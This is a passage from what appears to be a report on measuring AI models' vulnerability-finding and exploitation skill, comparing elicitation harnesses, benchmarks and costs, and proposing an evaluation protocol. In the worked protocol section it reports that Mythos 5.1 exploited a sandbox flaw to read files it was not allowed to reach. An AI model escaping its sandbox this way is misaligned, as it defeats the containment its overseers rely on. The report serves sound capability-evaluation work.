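Hiding the bug's name would not have prevented this, because the model remembered the software's history. A better remedy is to use newer bugs. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still achieved full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't explain all of its lead. Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

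An evaluator could do the same for an AIxCC system, using either recent bugs from OSS-Fuzz projects or new ones written by hand. Recent real bugs take less work to collect but soon become old. Handwritten bugs last longer if the evaluator keeps them secret, but then outsiders can't check the test, which weakens the case for using public systems. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish each set of challenges when a new set replaces it.

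### Failures that look like inability

A complicated system can fail in ways that make the model look weak. Huang and colleagues found one such fault during the second practice round. FuzzingBrain ran several PoV strategies in parallel that saved their inputs under the same name in the same folder. When one strategy wrote a file that crashed the program, another could overwrite it with one that did not. The system then submitted the wrong file, and the attempt was scored as a failure even though the model had found the bug.

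An evaluator can catch many of these faults with controls, such as saving every input the model produces and retesting them all after the run. But this takes time, and the evaluator has to suspect a fault before looking for one. A developer has less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score if that score lets it release the model with fewer safeguards. Publishing the logs would help because outsiders could check them for faults.

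Simple elicitation harnesses have fewer parts that can break, but they can still understate a model's ability. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, a test the FuzzingBrain team published in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 often stopped early. Its median run used 51 of the 100 turns allowed, although it was instructed to continue until it was certain there was nothing left to find. Sonnet 4.6 usually used all 100 turns and scored slightly better on the easier challenges. A longer search might have raised Opus's score without any change in its ability.

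### Comparison over time or the highest possible score?

Safety assessments have two conflicting aims. The evaluator should keep the elicitation harness fixed to see whether models are improving, but should estimate the risk from a new model with the best harness available, which changes over time.

Let M(m) be the highest score that model m reaches in any available elicitation harness. By the definition of the elicitation gap, M(m) = S(h₀, m) + gap(h₀, m). The increase from an old model to a new one is therefore

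M(new) − M(old) = [S(h₀, new) − S(h₀, old)] + [gap(h₀, new) − gap(h₀, old)].

The first bracket is the improvement a fixed test measures. The second is the change in the elicitation gap, which is what the test misses. A fixed test measures the increase correctly only if this gap stays the same.

The invented scores from the start of this report show how relying on one harness can misstate the improvement between models. The best available score rose from 40 with the older model to 55 with the newer one, an increase of 15. The engineered security system's score rose from 40 to 50, so an assessment that used only that system would understate the increase by 5. The simple command-line loop's score rose from 12 to 30, which would overstate the increase by 3. In practice, new elicitation harnesses also become available between the two tests, and these can raise the older model's best available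 score too.

Whichever harness is chosen as the standard, it may not be the best one for the next model. An assessment should therefore report at least two scores, one from a fixed harness and one from the strongest harness the evaluator could find. The score from the fixed harness is better for tracking progress, but evaluators should use the score from the strongest harness to decide which safeguards the model needs.

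### The FuzzingBrain team's simpler test

In their 2025 slides, Huang and colleagues planned to turn their competition system into "a standardized benchmark" for comparing models. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, from members of the same team, instead gives the model only three simple tools and has it look for inputs that crash a program in as many different ways as possible.

The test prevents direct fuzzing because, according to the paper, the score would otherwise depend on how long the model could fuzz instead of how well it understood the code. A full AIxCC system has the same problem as a benchmark, since BugBuster and Atlantis can find many bugs by fuzzing.

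The paper also criticises tests that accept only one predefined bug, because a model may find a different real one. FuzzingBrain-Bench instead gives credit for any repeatable crash outside the fuzz target. It runs each input three times and groups crashes by the type of fault and up to three functions involved. Two routes to the same bug can therefore count as two crashes, so the benchmark credits at most three per challenge.

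The team ran three Claude models on 77 challenges, with a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes each:

| Model | Challenges with a crash (of 77) | Score (of 579) | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | $43 |

The number of challenges solved is easier to interpret than the score. The team gave more weight to challenges that the three models had found difficult, and acknowledges that this is circular. The 13 challenges that no model solved account for 195 of the 579 points, so no model could have scored above 384. A model that crashed 78% of the programs therefore appears to have scored only 34%.

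Opus 4.8's result is impressive given such simple tools and a short time limit. It also leaves less room for improvement than the score suggests. Every challenge comes from a published bug report, so contamination will become a problem here too. The low cost is a clear advantage because an evaluator could repeat a full run, at $43 to $253 each, several times for every new model.

The test deliberately leaves out starting a fuzzer, which an attacker would do. This makes it a good fixed test of the model but a poor estimate of M. The paper doesn't say whether the team has given up its earlier plan, and a full system could still be useful for estimating M.

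### The CSAW student contest

CSAW, a cybersecurity competition for students, has also reused AIxCC work without adopting a finalist's complete system. In its 2026 Cyber Reasoning Challenge, teams of up to four students build systems that find and patch bugs in C and C++ projects. The organisers provide Team Atlanta's evaluation infrastructure, so students don't have to write their own scoring software. The starter kit contains two working systems, one based on Codex and the other on Claude Code. Andrew Chin, who works on OSS-CRS, is one of the two organisers.

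The contest shows that the testing layer is useful to people outside the original teams, but it provides little evidence about whether Atlantis is a good way to test models. The contest starts from a plain coding agent, perhaps because students can understand and change one more easily.

Safety assessments could borrow some of the contest's rules. Each team has to freeze its code before the qualifying round and hand in its agents' logs, and the organisers rerun the frozen version during an audit. A PoV counts only if it causes the expected crash in the vulnerable program and does not crash the corrected version. This avoids giving credit for unrelated faults, but it also rejects real bugs that the organisers did not expect. An assessment could count those separately, since an attacker could use them.

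### Four options for a standard

| Option | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| One released system | Outsiders can inspect and rerun it | Its 2025 design may hold newer models back |
| Several elicitation harnesses in OSS-CRS | Same targets and budgets for all | The ports of the finalists' systems are incomplete |
| A minimal agent | Cheap, with few parts that can fail | Underestimates users with better tools |
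| The best result from a panel | Closest to the most a model can do | Expensive, and the best score is partly luck |

The first option is the weakest. A single released system is harder to maintain than a minimal agent, and nobody has shown that it gets better results from a current model than Claude Code does. An evaluator would have to accept a complicated fixed test without knowing whether its scores came close to the highest the model could achieve.

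A single general-purpose agent would not be enough either. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 tasks that involve fixing vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it, and the model produced secure fixes in 19.0% of them. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the model reached 29% on the same tasks in Cursor, another agent. An assessment that used only Claude Code would therefore have underestimated Fable 5 on these tasks. The difference could be larger or smaller for finding vulnerabilities.

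The best approach combines the other three options. A minimal agent, such as the one in FuzzingBrain-Bench, would provide the fixed score. The evaluator would then use OSS-CRS to run a panel of stronger elicitation harnesses, including at least one plain coding agent and one component of an AIxCC system. If the AIxCC component never found anything the others missed, the evaluator could drop it without interrupting the fixed series.

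The evaluator would have to choose the best member of the panel carefully, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance. Suppose four elicitation harnesses each find 60 bugs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. If the evaluator ran each one once and reported the highest score, that score would average about 65. Choosing the harness on a separate set of development challenges, as METR recommends, avoids this error.

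### A worked protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much better Claude Mythos 5.2 is at finding bugs than Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the improvement Anthropic reports for its new model, which an outsider might want to check. The design below is only an example, but its limits and computing costs come from CRSBench.

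The evaluator first prepares 50 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects, including some in C and some in Java, with 10 for development and 40 for the test. The evaluator keeps them unpublished until the test ends and stores the correct answers on a separate machine. The separate machine matters because, according to Anthropic, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach.

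Both models then run in three elicitation harnesses:

- a minimal agent with three tools, which stays the same from year to year
- a plain coding agent, such as Claude Code
- Atlantis-Multilang in OSS-CRS, with every model name mapped to the model under test

The evaluator can adjust the coding agent and Atlantis using the ten development vulnerabilities, giving both models the same number of attempts. The code then stays fixed. Each model gets three trials on each of the 40 test vulnerabilities in each elicitation harness. Each trial has 16 processor cores and is limited to eight hours and $30 of model use.

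Several controls make the results easier to interpret. Running the project's own fuzzers with the same cores and time but no model shows which bugs can be found without one. The evaluator saves every input from every run and tests it again afterwards, in case the system lost a successful one. The evaluator can also search the logs for refusals, early stopping and any fuzzers that the coding agent started by itself. OSS-CRS now has a triage mode that groups unexpected crashes likely to share a cause, so a person has fewer to check.

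Evaluators should also log which model answered each request. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic found that this happened so consistently in its cyber tests that Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, an evaluator who used it because Mythos 5.2 was unavailable would mostly measure the older model.

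The $30 limit might still be too low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, Opus 4.8 read about 84 tokens for every one it wrote. At that ratio, and without discounts for repeated text, $30 buys about 3.6 million tokens of Mythos 5.2. AISI found that some cyber tasks needed 10 to 50 million. The evaluator could therefore choose ten vulnerabilities that Mythos 5.2 missed and give it one long run on each, with 50 million tokens and up to 24 hours. These results should stay separate from the main scores, because the older model doesn't get the longer runs.

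OpenSSF reports that CRSBench's 245,330 CPU-hours cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents each. At that rate, the whole protocol would cost at most about $35,000:

| Part | Trials | Model use | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs (2 models × 3 elicitation harnesses × 40 vulnerabilities × 3 trials) | 720 | $21,600 | $3,800 |
| Fuzzers without a model (40 vulnerabilities × 3 trials) | 120 | $0 | $600 |
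| Development (2 models × 2 elicitation harnesses × 10 vulnerabilities × 3 rounds) | 120 | $3,600 | $600 |
| Long runs with Mythos 5.2 | 10 | $4,200 | $200 |
| Total | 970 | $29,400 | $5,200 |

The actual cost would probably be lower, because many trials would finish early and providers often charge less for repeated text. An evaluator with less money could stop testing the older model once its scores were recorded, as long as the targets and elicitation harnesses had not changed.

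The evaluator would publish four main results for each model: the minimal agent's score, the score of the elicitation harness that did best on the development set, the number of bugs that the fuzzers missed, and a list of which vulnerabilities each combination found. The evaluator should also make the other elicitation harnesses' scores available, because the development set has only ten vulnerabilities and the evaluator may have picked the wrong harness.

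Even this protocol could only detect a large improvement. Suppose the two models' results differ on ten of the 40 vulnerabilities, with Mythos 5.2 finding nine of those and Opus 4.6 finding one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time, so the evaluator could not be confident from that result that the newer model was better. More trials on the same vulnerabilities would reduce the variation between runs, but the evaluator would need more vulnerabilities to measure a smaller improvement reliably.

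Those vulnerabilities are probably the most expensive part, and the table doesn't include them. If a specialist needed two days to write and check each one, 50 would take 100 working days. The evaluator might also have to replace them sooner than planned, because a provider that keeps data from the test would have copies of all the projects and many of the inputs that crash them.
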